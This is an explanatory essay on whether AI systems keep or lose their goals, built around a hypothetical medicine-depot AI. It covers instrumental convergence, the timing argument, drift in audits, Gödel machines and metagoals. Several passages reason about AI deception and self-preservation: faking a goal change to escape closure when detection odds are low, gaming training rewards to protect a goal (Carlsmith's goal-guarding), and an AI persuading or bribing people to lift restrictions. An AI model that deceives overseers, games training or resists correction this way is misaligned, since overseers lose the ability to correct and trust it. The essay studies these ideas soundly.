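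The depot AI could face a milder version, in which the health authority wants it to value emergency stock and will probably close the depot if it doesn't. If the AI keeps its present goal, the depot has a 70 per cent chance of closure, so the AI expects 0.3 × 96 = 28.8 punctual deliveries a month. If inspectors can confirm that it has adopted a mixed goal, the depot will certainly stay open and make 80 punctual deliveries a month. The AI should therefore adopt the mixed goal if punctual delivery is all that counts.

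The system could also pretend to have changed its goal. If the inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of detecting this and closing the depot, it would expect 0.7 × 96 = 67.2 deliveries, which is worse than changing. Pretending would be better if the chance of detection were less than 1 in 6. So whether the system keeps its goal depends partly on how well it can deceive people. Miller and his co-authors similarly conclude that an AI's choice to change its final goal will often depend on its intelligence.

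They illustrate this with a story about an AI that at first wants only paperclips. It needs its programmers not to switch it off, but a promise to respect their welfare wouldn't be credible, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers' welfare and humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

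Miller and colleagues don't expect this of every system. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to reassure anyone. One with a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes, while an AI in extreme competition might give up almost all of its original utility function to survive. These predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and the story is fiction, but they show that any forecast based only on an agent's current goal leaves out important information. To predict the depot AI's goal next year, one would also need to know what the inspectors want and how well they can read its code.

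### Keeping a goal through training

An agent may want to keep its goal and still fail. An AI model in training can't decline an update, because training changes the model's internal numbers whenever that makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith's report on whether AI models will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, examines one way a model might try to protect its goal. If the model deliberately earns high rewards, training may be less likely to change its goal. Carlsmith calls the idea that this works the goal-guarding hypothesis.

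In the extreme version of this hypothesis, the model's goal stops changing completely. A model that is already trying its best to earn reward can't improve by trying to do something else, so training would only make it more skilful. Carlsmith finds this argument most convincing if the model has a separate "goal slot", and more questionable if its goals and skills overlap.

Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, after which a trillionaire will give her billions of dollars to spend as she likes. After every attempt, a machine adjusts her brain to make whatever she just did more likely if she stacked better than expected, and less likely if she stacked worse. If the extreme version is right, she can keep her values intact by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith thinks she might well come to love good stacking and feel revulsion at a misplaced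 brick, and might then spend the billions on more bricks.

The depot AI would run a similar risk if its designers retrained it every month to keep stock high. It might fill the shelves only to prevent training from changing its delivery goal. The code for filling them would then be instrumental to protecting that goal. But each round of training would strengthen whatever produced full shelves, including any liking for them, so the AI's attempt to preserve its goal could cause drift.

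Carlsmith raises another problem, which he credits to Katja Grace. Many different goals could lead a model to seek high rewards for strategic reasons. A model that wants to escape and make paperclips would behave the same way in training as one that wants to escape and make staples. Reward therefore doesn't favor either goal, and the model's goal could "float around" between them. If the first model knew that it would end up wanting staples, it would have little reason to seek high rewards, and Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't try.

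The strategy can make sense even if the extreme version is false. Training might change a model that wants paperclips into one that wants blue paperclips. If blue paint adds 10 per cent to the cost of a paperclip, the money for 1,000 ordinary paperclips would make about 909 blue ones. The original model might accept getting about 9 per cent fewer paperclips if resisting training would change its goal even more. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that someone like Bob, who works on a factory farm to fund animal charities, may become hardened to the suffering around him and still donate the money in the end. His plan fails if he stops caring about animals altogether.

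A model might also adopt a rule such as "if my goal is no longer paperclips, perform badly", so that training wouldn't change its goal. But training could remove the rule instead. The model would also need to know its own goal well enough to detect tiny changes in it, which Carlsmith thinks would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman.

### Changes the agent doesn't evaluate

Each of these strategies requires the agent to expect a change to its goal. Everitt and colleagues go further and assume that the agent knows exactly how each action will modify it. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

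A realistic agent also uses its own beliefs to predict the results of a change. Suppose the depot AI considers handing every decision to the stocking routine. It judges the plan by punctual delivery and correctly foresees that the routine will take over, but its forecast of shortages is out of date. It approves the plan expecting to gain one punctual delivery per reserve, and instead loses half of one. The theorem still holds, because it shows only that the agent's choices are best according to its beliefs.

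The theorem's agent also calculates expected values exactly, so it would reject even a policy that fails on 1 morning in 1,000. A system that could test only a small sample of mornings would usually miss this fault.

Much drift happens without the agent deciding whether to allow it. Everitt and his co-authors state that in the model, standard learning algorithms, such as those that update a table of cached values, don't count as modifying their own policy. The numbers in the depot's table change every day, but the rule for updating them stays the same, so in the model the system follows one policy throughout. The value of holding boxes grows without the system ever comparing its old values with the new ones and deciding which to keep.

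The same is true if the depot AI gradually changes its interpretation of "on time". At every stage, it would reject a proposal to stop caring about punctual delivery.

Gandhi can refuse the murder pill because someone offers it to him and he knows what it does. If someone secretly mixed a trace of the drug into each of his meals, he would have no reason to refuse the food.

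## Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Suppose Gandhi knows exactly what the murder pill does and takes it anyway. He may be acting against his moral beliefs. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument implies that he is also making a practical mistake, because he wants nobody to die and is making deaths more likely. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that he is making a practical mistake.

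This criticism concerns one part of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, and Omohundro and Bostrom count goal preservation among these. They wanted the thesis to hold for almost any superintelligence, so they can't assume that it has Gandhi's conscience. They have to show that an agent would keep its goal simply as a means of achieving it.

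### Marian's wall

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't, she will lose the goal before the second day. She paints well all day but doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half painted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines its subject as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that Marian never falls short of this standard. Applied to her, their argument runs roughly as follows:

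1. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. On the first day, Marian has the goal of a blue wall and is taking the means to it.
3. On the second day, she isn't taking the means, but a blue wall is no longer her goal.
4. So at no time is she instrumentally irrational.

The paper doesn't deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Southan even said in the online discussion of the paper that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational. The paper claims only that dropping the goal isn't irrational, so either choice can be permissible.

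The argument concerns means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to an end, rather than ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. An ends-rational agent could change its goal, for example if it decided that the goal was pointless. But people who accept the convergence thesis usually also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. They therefore can't count on a superintelligence to choose its ends well. Southan and co-authors assume that it doesn't, and argue that even an agent that reasons only about means could drop its goal without making a mistake.

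Such an agent might also lack a reason that people have to keep a goal. If the last person on Earth gives up her goal of having consistent values and is worse off as a result, she has made a mistake about her own good, which an AI without well-being couldn't do. Southan adds that if an AI keeps its goal because it can't change it, that doesn't support the convergence thesis either, since the thesis is about what agents have reason to do.

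### Taking the means or giving up the end

The second premise is the weak point, because pressing the button looks like one of the means to a blue wall. Whether Marian has to press it depends partly on what instrumental rationality demands. Philosophers distinguish two versions of the demand:

- Narrow: if you have a goal, rationality requires you to take the necessary means to it.
- Wide: rationality requires you either to take the necessary means or to give up the goal.

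Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, gives the example of someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes she has to intend to register online, but doesn't intend to register. Her attitudes don't fit together. The narrow version requires her to register as long as she intends to swim, while the wide version also allows her to resolve the conflict by dropping the race.

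One attraction of the wide version is that a bad goal doesn't create a duty to carry it out. Raz points out in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. The narrow version seems to require the poisoning as soon as he adopts the goal, but he can satisfy the wide version by abandoning the murder. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a later reply to critics, Raz holds more generally that having a goal doesn't provide a reason, although having worthwhile ends can affect the reasons a person has.

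The wide version clearly helps Southan, Ward and Semler, because an agent can always comply with it by giving up the goal. But this argument works best when the agent gives up the goal at once.

Suppose the depot AI learns on Monday that an update will rewrite its record on Friday night to read "keep stock high". It could cancel the update with one command, but does nothing. It still has the goal of punctual delivery until Friday night, and it knows that next month's deliveries depend on cancelling. It has neither taken the means nor given up the goal, so for those five days it seems to violate even the wide version.

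### The moment of deciding

Southan et al. call this kind of worry the delay objection. A critic in the discussion argued for it using Marian's case. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall, but her choice will prevent one. So her mistake happens on the first day, before she loses the goal.

In reply, Southan, Ward and Semler accept that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need later. If the depot AI sold its vans on Monday, knowing it had deliveries to make on Tuesday, it would be irrational on Monday. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without the vans, the AI will fail on Tuesday at a goal it still has, whereas if it loses the goal instead, the late deliveries won't be failures at any goal it has by then.

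The critic answered that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it. This seems right, because achieving a goal also depends on luck. The depot AI might sell its vans and still deliver everything on time because a neighbour happens to lend it some others, but selling them would still be irrational. It might also plan perfectly and lose every van in a flood, which wouldn't make it irrational. So an agent's never failing at a goal it still has doesn't show that it chose well.

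The reason for the exception also seems to apply too widely. Suppose a dying woman wants her daughter to have her house but can't be bothered to sign a will. By the time the house goes to someone else, she has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. Yet her neglect looks like a clear failure to take the means to an end. Southan et al. could reply that their exception covers only means that consist in keeping the goal, which signing a will does not. They would then need another reason for treating those means differently.

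Brunero's paper gives the critic some further support. He argues that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend to do but haven't started. A requirement that applies on Monday can therefore concern a delivery next month, even if the AI hasn't begun to prepare for it.

The step from "at no time" to "never irrational" is also questionable. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, whose theory Brunero is discussing, denies that an agent's rationality over a period depends only on its rationality at each moment. *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends* gives the example of someone with a long project who may prefer, at every moment, to listen to the radio a little longer. No particular minute of listening ruins the project, but if she always does what she prefers, she never finishes it. Tenenbaum concludes that she is sometimes permitted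 to turn off the radio against her preference, and that she must do so on some of those occasions.

If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she makes no mistake at any single moment. But the radio listener has her project the whole time, while Marian loses hers halfway through. To show that Marian is irrational, Tenenbaum would need an extra rule against dropping projects, and Southan could fairly ask whether such a rule still concerns only means.

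### Goals that depend on wanting them

The reply to the delay objection is more convincing for some goals than for others. In another example, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A critic counted one failure if she drops the goal and none if she keeps it. Southan counted none in either case, because eating cake was no longer Ronya's goal when she declined. However, Southan also said cake wasn't the best example.

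Most people would probably side with Southan about the cake. Someone who likes cake normally wants to eat it only while she likes it, and wouldn't take a pill to keep liking it. Gandhi's wish that people not be killed is different, because he wants them to stay alive even if he stops caring about them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses the distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences to explain why his dog drops something disgusting when asked, even though, the request aside, the dog would rather eat it. A depot AI could similarly prefer punctual deliveries only as long as punctual delivery is its goal. It would then work hard until Friday night and not object to the update. But if it wants the medicines to arrive next month whatever its goal is by then, letting the update run works against what it wants. The goal "get medicines to clinics on time"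 could describe either preference.

Another critic objected that what Southan, Ward and Semler describe isn't a goal. The critic argued that a goal has to work like a desire, through mechanisms that select whatever the system expects to achieve it. A system with such mechanisms would reject a plan to abandon the goal for the same reason it rejects other bad plans. The critic compared having a goal without these mechanisms to telling a boss that you have the goal of finishing a report when you have no desire to finish it. Southan agreed that the argument needed more work on this point and was writing another paper about it.

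Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, which creates a difficulty for both sides. If Marian knows that she will stop painting tomorrow, does nothing about it, and still intends to finish the wall, she is ignoring a necessary means, and the critics are right. If she no longer intends to finish it, she gave up the goal when she left the button alone, so she had no goal left to betray. Someone who merely hopes that the wall will be finished is in neither position. The story doesn't include enough about how Marian's intentions guide her for an observer to tell which description fits her.

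Southan doubts that a terminal goal in itself gives an agent a reason to protect it. In one example, Ally treats everyone's interests as her own, and Egon cares only about himself. If someone claimed that both ought to protect their goals, Southan would ask why, and would ask the same about an AI whose goal is to destroy buildings. A critic replied that some agents protect their goals because of how they evaluate the future, and that this way of evaluating isn't part of the goal's content.

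### Two ways to add up the future

That critic used two formulas to show the difference:

E[Σₜ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]

E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

*s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, for example what happens at the depot in a particular month. *V* is the standard that scores each state. Σ means adding up the scores for all the times, and *E* is again the expected value. *t*₀ is the time when the agent chooses.

With the first formula, the agent scores every future state by its current standard, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. With the second, it scores each state by the standard it will have at that time, much as their hedonistic agent does.

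Suppose the depot AI can make 80 on-time deliveries this month and 80 next month if it keeps its goal. If it lets the update change its goal, it will make only 10 next month and have 500 boxes in stock. By its present standard, keeping the goal scores 80 + 80 = 160 and changing it scores 80 + 10 = 90, so it keeps the goal. But if it judges each month by the standard it holds that month, and the new standard gives a point for every box in stock, changing the goal scores 80 + 500 = 580, so it lets the update run.

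The second result depends on the units. If the new standard gave a point for each pallet of 50 boxes, the same shelves would score 10 and the total would be 90, so the AI would cancel the update even though nothing at the depot was different. An agent that uses the second formula has to compare scores from two different standards, and there is no natural exchange rate between deliveries and boxes.

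An agent using the second formula, like the hedonistic agent, wouldn't be neutral about its goal, because it would prefer a goal that was very easy to achieve. The critic who introduced the formulas thought every formal version of a goal that an agent wouldn't protect was quite strange, and believed nobody had yet found a satisfying way to describe an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

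Southan suggested a different reading, on which the agent does use its present goal to evaluate the future, but disregards any failure that happens when it no longer has the goal. One way to formalise this is to count only the months in which the agent still has its goal. Whether it keeps the goal then depends on whether it counts successes or failures. If it counts successes, keeping the goal scores 160 and dropping it scores 80, so the agent keeps it. If it counts failures, and expects five late deliveries in each month that it has the goal, keeping the goal results in ten failures and dropping it results in five, so the agent prefers to drop it.

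This shows how hard it would be to build an agent whose behaviour matches the verdict that either choice is fine. It doesn't refute the timing argument, because Southan says the argument isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't predict what an agent will do.

Several critics suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. One imagined an AI choosing between two actions. Both make ten paperclips today, but one also changes the AI's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only at the next step is indifferent between them. An agent that looks five days ahead, at ten paperclips a day, expects 50 if it keeps the goal and 10 if it changes it. Southan replied that how far ahead the agent looks doesn't matter, because the dispute is over whether the missing 40 paperclips count against an agent that no longer wants them.

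Even an agent that looks ahead can, like the realistic agent, make harmless changes to its goal. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone loses nothing by deleting the clause about killing if it has only one step left and killing couldn't produce extra paperclips in that step.

Miller and colleagues in effect use the first formula when they expect a paperclip-making AI to judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result. This assumption is natural, but it concerns how the agent evaluates its future as well as what it wants. Two depots with the same recorded goal and the same forecasts could therefore respond differently to the same update.

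### From a useful means to a likely choice

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study the convergence thesis and finds that instrumental rationality does bias agents towards keeping their desires, even if those desires are random, though a bias allows exceptions. Decision theory normally scores an option by what the agent wants when it chooses, and Southan, Ward and Semler question that assumption. Gallow's result therefore supports Bostrom's conjecture about agents that evaluate their options this way, but it can't show that rationality requires agents to do so.

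Thorstad's shutdown paper cites both Gallow and Southan's group as critics of the convergence argument. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and that agents are likely to pursue those things. Southan, Ward and Semler accept something like the first claim about goal preservation, but deny that means-rationality is enough to derive the second from it.

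Thorstad doubts that step for a different reason. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise pass up something that would help with one of them. In the shutdown paper he adds that we would need to know all of the agent's goals and how much weight each one has.

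Suppose the depot AI values each punctual delivery at 1 point and obeying an instruction from its designers at 100 points. They tell it to accept the update, which will result in 70 fewer punctual deliveries next month and no losses afterwards, because the depot is about to close. By the AI's present standard, accepting is better by 30 points, so it would abandon its delivery goal even if the critics are right about Marian. If the depot stayed open for another year and lost 70 deliveries every month, the loss would be 840 points and the AI would refuse.

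Someone who accepts the timing argument can still expect many AIs to guard their goals. The critic with the two formulas expected people to build agents of the first kind, because humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it rests on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom might like. This prediction is about the systems people are likely to build and may not hold for a truly alien superintelligence.

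### Drift that the agent can see coming

Southan says that the paper concerns intentional changes of goal, so the dispute doesn't extend to drift that the agent never notices.

Drift can also change the means without changing the goal. If the depot AI still has the goal of punctual deliveries and learns that its forecast of shortages is out of date, it has an ordinary instrumental reason to correct the forecast. The timing argument doesn't justify leaving it uncorrected, because the late deliveries will be failures at a goal the AI still has. The argument matters only when drift in the code would also change the goal.

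Suppose the depot AI sees such a change coming. For the next three months, its drifting stocking routine will make one delivery late each month. After that, the AI will value full shelves for their own sake, and 20 deliveries will be late in each of the remaining nine months of the year. Closing for a morning to repair the routine would prevent all this but make six deliveries late.

Judged by its present goal of punctual delivery, the system should close for the repair, because 3 + 9 × 20 = 183 deliveries will be late without it and only six with it. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the 180 late deliveries after the change don't make skipping the repair irrational, because the system will no longer have that goal. Only the three late deliveries before the change count against skipping the repair, and the repair would cause six. On their view, carrying out the repair wouldn't be irrational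 either, since it would help the system achieve the goal it has today. But if the repair made only two deliveries late, even their view would require it, because it would prevent three while the goal lasted.

If they are right, instrumental rationality alone doesn't require a system to keep its code serving its original goal once the code is about to change that goal. The system might still repair the code because its designers made it judge the whole year by today's standard, or because it cares about the patients whatever its future goals are. A clinic manager who wants to know whether the depot will close for the morning would learn more from how the system scores next year's deliveries than from a theory of rationality.

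Even under the first formula, an agent protects only the goal it has when it chooses. If the depot AI first notices the drift in the fourth month, *t*₀ is the fourth month, and the AI will protect its new goal of full shelves. To make it keep judging by punctual delivery, the designers would have to store that standard where drift couldn't change it and make the decision code use it for every decision.

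## Whether a system can repair its own drift

Storing a goal safely isn't enough to correct code that has drifted. In depot B, the sentence about punctual delivery has survived unchanged, but the system has kept holding boxes back. To correct the code, the system has to notice that the code no longer serves the goal and find a change that would help. The goal must also have enough control over the code for the system to make that change.

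### What a repair needs

The system can't detect the fault by counting late deliveries alone. Suppose depot A has ten late deliveries in a month. Traffic may have caused some of them, and the reserve may have prevented more. To judge the reserve, the system has to estimate what would have happened without it, using its own forecast. If that forecast still overstates the chance of a shortage, the system will approve the old routine.

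A system may notice a fault too late to fix it fully. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents that stray from their task. Whether an agent can recover depends on what it did after it began to stray. The paper calls a change irreversible if the agent can't restore the earlier state with the information it has when it tries to recover. If the depot held insulin past its expiry date, correcting the routine would help with future orders but wouldn't make the old insulin usable. If the depot also overwrote its delivery log to save space, it would have lost much of the evidence that the reserve was doing harm.

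The record has authority in depot A, where the system scores its plans by it, but none in depot B. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes building authority into a system's design by arranging its goals in five layers. Fixed safety rules are at the top, followed by the founding mission, the owner's goal, an objective the agent derives from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. A depot system designed this way would have to set aside "keep the shelves full" whenever it delayed deliveries, provided that some part of the code detected the conflict.

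Restoring a live record may still leave much of the drift in place. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a language-model agent a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On five tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch with incomplete data, another model rated how decisive the answers were. The original agent scored 2.0, the changed agent 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4. So 68 per cent of the shift remained:

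(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the description lowered the score from 7.0, but the memories kept most of the change going. This was a small, preliminary test on one family of models, and the agent had no routine for comparing its behaviour with its description. The result is evidence that repairing a record doesn't automatically repair the rest of the system, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a routine would fail.

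### Drift in the checking routine

Suppose the depot's designers add an audit that compares each day's work with the goal record. The audit is instrumental code too, because it exists to help get medicines delivered. If it starts to count an order as delivered once the box has a label, it will report labelled orders as delivered even if the vans never leave the yard. The designers could add a second audit to check the first, but that one could also drift, and so could a third.

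This regress does less harm if the audits fail in different ways. If each of two audits misses one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred. But if both rely on the same screen for the word "delivered", they will make the same mistake. A third audit would need a different source, such as the clinics' own receipts, to catch it.

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a similar blind spot in Max, one of his team's OmegaClaw agents. These agents combine a language model with a long-term memory and a system for logical reasoning. Max examined seven of its beliefs about itself and found nothing wrong, but when a colleague challenged the same beliefs, some turned out to be inflated. This anecdote relies on Max's own account, which gives the number of inflated beliefs as five in one message and two in another. Even so,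 Goertzel and Max sensibly concluded that audits should run on a schedule or come from outside, because an agent that can't see a contradiction won't start an audit to look for it.

Even a checker that never drifts has limits. Suppose a gate must always give an answer and approve exactly those changes that would be improvements. Someone could submit a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either answer would be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for gates where the proposed changes can depend on the gate itself, and recommends limiting the evaluation and the set of proposals. An audit that runs every update on the same 10,000 orders for a fixed time avoids the paradox, but its verdict covers only those orders.

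### Proof before every change

A gate can also avoid approving harmful changes by rejecting everything it can't prove to be an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with a program for its ordinary work and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, the costs of its actions and its utility function. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that

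u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

where *u* is its present utility function. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. So the machine doesn't simply take the first improvement it comes across. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for a different one.

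The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. It can also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old function. If a task rewards only repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete the proof searcher to save time.

This design offers an answer to the regress. The checker is part of the code the machine can change, so changing the checker also requires a proof, and that proof must account for all the later changes the new checker would allow. In Schmidhuber's words, the levels are "collapsed into one", so no further checker is needed above the first.

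The proof still depends on the axioms, which can be consistent but false. If they fix the chance of a shortage at the out-of-date 40 per cent, the machine can correctly prove from them that a reserve is worthwhile, and clinics will still wait for their medicines. If the axioms instead leave the probability open for the machine to learn from experience, the designers only have to make sure that the axioms allow the true value.

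The machine also has to ignore improvements that it can't prove with its axioms or within the time it has. This protects it from bad rewrites but leaves a badly outdated routine in place until it finds a proof. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But an engineer could send out the reserve for a month, count the late deliveries and learn that the routine was at fault, without proving anything. Some earlier learning systems from his laboratory worked more like this engineer, changing themselves first and periodically undoing the changes that had not been followed by faster reward.

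Some changes also bypass the proof searcher, as when a faulty memory chip alters the stored utility function. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests that the machine reason about them with probabilities. That would help it plan for a fault, but if the fault destroyed the only copy of its utility function, the machine would have nothing to restore it from. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that even an agent that only looks for correlations between its actions and observations has to assume that its memory is reliable.

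Agents that act only on proof face another difficulty. Suppose the depot AI wants to build a successor that reasons as it does, but will do so only if it can prove that no clinic will run out of insulin. The successor will also act on its own proofs, so the first AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves about insulin is true. Because both use the same logic, the first AI would have to prove that its own logic is sound, which no consistent system of this kind can do. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that an agent rewriting itself can't even vouch for the reasoning it used before the change.

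A Gödel machine instead proves which program has the higher expected utility, but Schmidhuber's theorem assumes, without proving, that the machine's axioms are consistent. Other researchers have tried to weaken the requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes different logics. Designers could also prevent the system from changing some of its code. In the depot, that might be the audit and the definition of "on time".

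### A goal about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that such restrictions would hold in very capable systems. The parts that can change would find ways around the parts that can't, and the system might persuade or bribe people to lift the restriction. He proposes a metagoal instead, which is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change must be smaller than the one before:

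d(next goal, current goal) < c × d(current goal, previous goal)

Here *d* measures how different two goals are, and *c* is a number below 1. If the first change has size 1 and *c* is 0.5, the next changes must be smaller than 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total change stays below 2. If *c* is 0.9, the total can come close to 10. So the goal will settle, but possibly far from where it started. If designers gave this metagoal to the system in depot C after the update, its goal would settle somewhere near high stock.

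The idea comes from a theorem about functions that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying such a function repeatedly leads to a single fixed point. Goertzel applies the theorem to the probabilities of the system's possible states. He expects the goals to keep varying slightly around a stable pattern, because random events keep disturbing them.

He describes his proofs as rough sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the environment might disturb the goals faster than the metagoal steadies them, or self-modification might gradually wear away the metagoal itself. The measure *d* might also miss something important. If the depot's measure ignored lateness, replacing "deliver on time" with "deliver eventually" would count as no change.

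The regress returns when Goertzel allows the metagoal and the measure to change too, because the system then has to judge a new measure by the old one. To argue that everything would still settle, he introduces another measure that never changes, but only the person analysing the system uses it. The AI itself has no fixed measure to consult, so a series of small changes to its own measure could make a large change of goal look small.

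### Deleting the sentence

The metagoal covers changes that a system chooses. In July 2026, Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, extended the idea to changes that a system merely undergoes, such as forgetting, damage and tampering. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal:

- A goal is stored if a sentence that expresses it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself are constrained so that they don't lead away from it.
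- It is possessed if the system's ordinary processes would rebuild it after someone deleted it.

To test whether a system possesses a goal, an experimenter deletes the goal's statement and waits to see if the goal returns. The system passes only if the regrown goal does roughly the same job as the old one and controls what the system does. Recovering the words alone isn't enough. Goertzel expects most present-day AI systems to fail, because their goal is in a prompt and they could just as easily pursue the opposite one. He argues that if someone could remove the thought "be honest" from a person's mind, the person's habits, memories and relationships would probably bring it back.

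He supports this with examples of people and animals whose brains recovered abilities after an injury. Recovering an ability is different from recovering a goal, so a closer comparison may be the salamander's limb, which regrows from wherever it is cut and stops when it is complete. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) treats this as a complex form of the process by which a cell compares its state with a set point and adjusts. A goal could grow back this way only if something that survived the deletion still determined what the finished goal should be.

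Goertzel thinks that OmegaClaw agents can have goals, because an agent's goal spreads through its long-term memory. To make a goal recoverable by design, he would store a statement of it together with the memories from which the agent learned it and the links through which it affects decisions. Repair rules would then derive the statement again from the memories if it was missing, or reconnect it to decisions if the links were lost.

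Experimenters could measure how much damage a goal can survive. They would copy the agent into an isolated environment, delete statements, erase memories or cut links, and record how long recovery took. Goertzel calls the result the goal's "regenerative depth". This measure should predict how the agent recovers from kinds of damage the experimenters had not tried, so a failed prediction would count against the theory.

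*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports that a language-model agent abandoned its own plan at practically every step when researchers removed only the store that held its commitments. That fits Goertzel's expectation that a stored goal, once lost, doesn't return by default. But the agent achieved none of its tasks in any case, and removing the whole store is more drastic than deleting one sentence, because the agent may have had nowhere to write a new commitment.

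### Repair against disturbance

Goertzel describes two kinds of protection for the goal. A gate checks the changes that the system chooses to make, and a web of memories and connections, which he calls the weave, allows a damaged goal to regrow. With only a gate, the goal erodes at a steady rate, because the gate does nothing about forgetting or faulty hardware. The weave isn't enough by itself either, since the system might choose a single change large enough to destroy it.

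A simple calculation, which is not Goertzel's, illustrates both problems. Let *d* be the number of deliveries a day that drifted code makes late. Each month, repair removes a fraction *r* of this number and new disturbances add *e*:

d(n+1) = (1 − r)d(n) + e

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.01. If the depot starts with no drift, *d* is 0.01 after one month, 0.018 after two and about 0.045 after ten. It settles at 0.05, where repair removes exactly as much drift as the disturbances add (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01). A depot that starts at 0.5 falls towards the same level. With no repair, *d* grows by 0.01 every month without limit, as with a goal that has a gate but no weave. In the earlier calculation about a hundred edits, losses also levelled off once later edits corrected old mistakes.

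The level of drift depends on *e* ÷ *r*, so weaker repair means more drift even if the disturbances stay the same. If *r* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 because other work takes up the computing time, *d* settles at 0.2 instead of 0.05. Goertzel warns that an attacker could weaken a goal in this way without changing it directly, and he recommends guaranteeing the repair process a minimum of resources.

In this formula, repair always works, however bad the damage is. To see why a gate matters, suppose instead that repair stops for good once *d* reaches 1, because by then the system has lost the memories that repair relies on. If *d* is at its usual 0.05 and the system approves a change that adds 2, it never recovers. A change that adds 0.6 is safe, because *d* rises only to 0.65 and then falls. But a second such change a month later raises *d* from 0.53 to 1.13, and repair stops. If the system always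 waits six months between such changes, *d* never rises above about 0.86.

The safety of a change therefore depends on how far the system has recovered from the last one. Goertzel reaches the same conclusion and wants the gate to compare damage with repair before every change. He argues that total drift stays below a fixed limit, even after thousands of changes, if repair removes more drift between changes than the next round of change and damage adds. If repair removes less, the system can lose its goal entirely even though each step looks harmless.

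Goertzel presents these results about the gate, the weave and the limit on drift as theorems, and says the proofs are in a separate technical paper. The theorems concern a model, and nobody has shown that a working agent meets its conditions. One condition is that small damage has only small effects, which may not hold for software, where a single wrong character can stop a program. Goertzel presents his belief that OmegaClaw agents have goals as a hypothesis to be tested, and in July he said the experiments would be done soon. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post he wrote shortly afterwards, describes a large set of planned tests for such agents but reports no measurements of regenerative depth.

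### Repair towards the wrong goal

In the calculation, *d* was the distance from the original goal of punctual delivery. A real repair process can only return a system to the goal now recorded in its memories and code. If the recorded goal has already moved a distance of 1 from the original, repair will keep the system close to the wrong goal. The measured distance will still be small, because the system measures it from the recorded goal.

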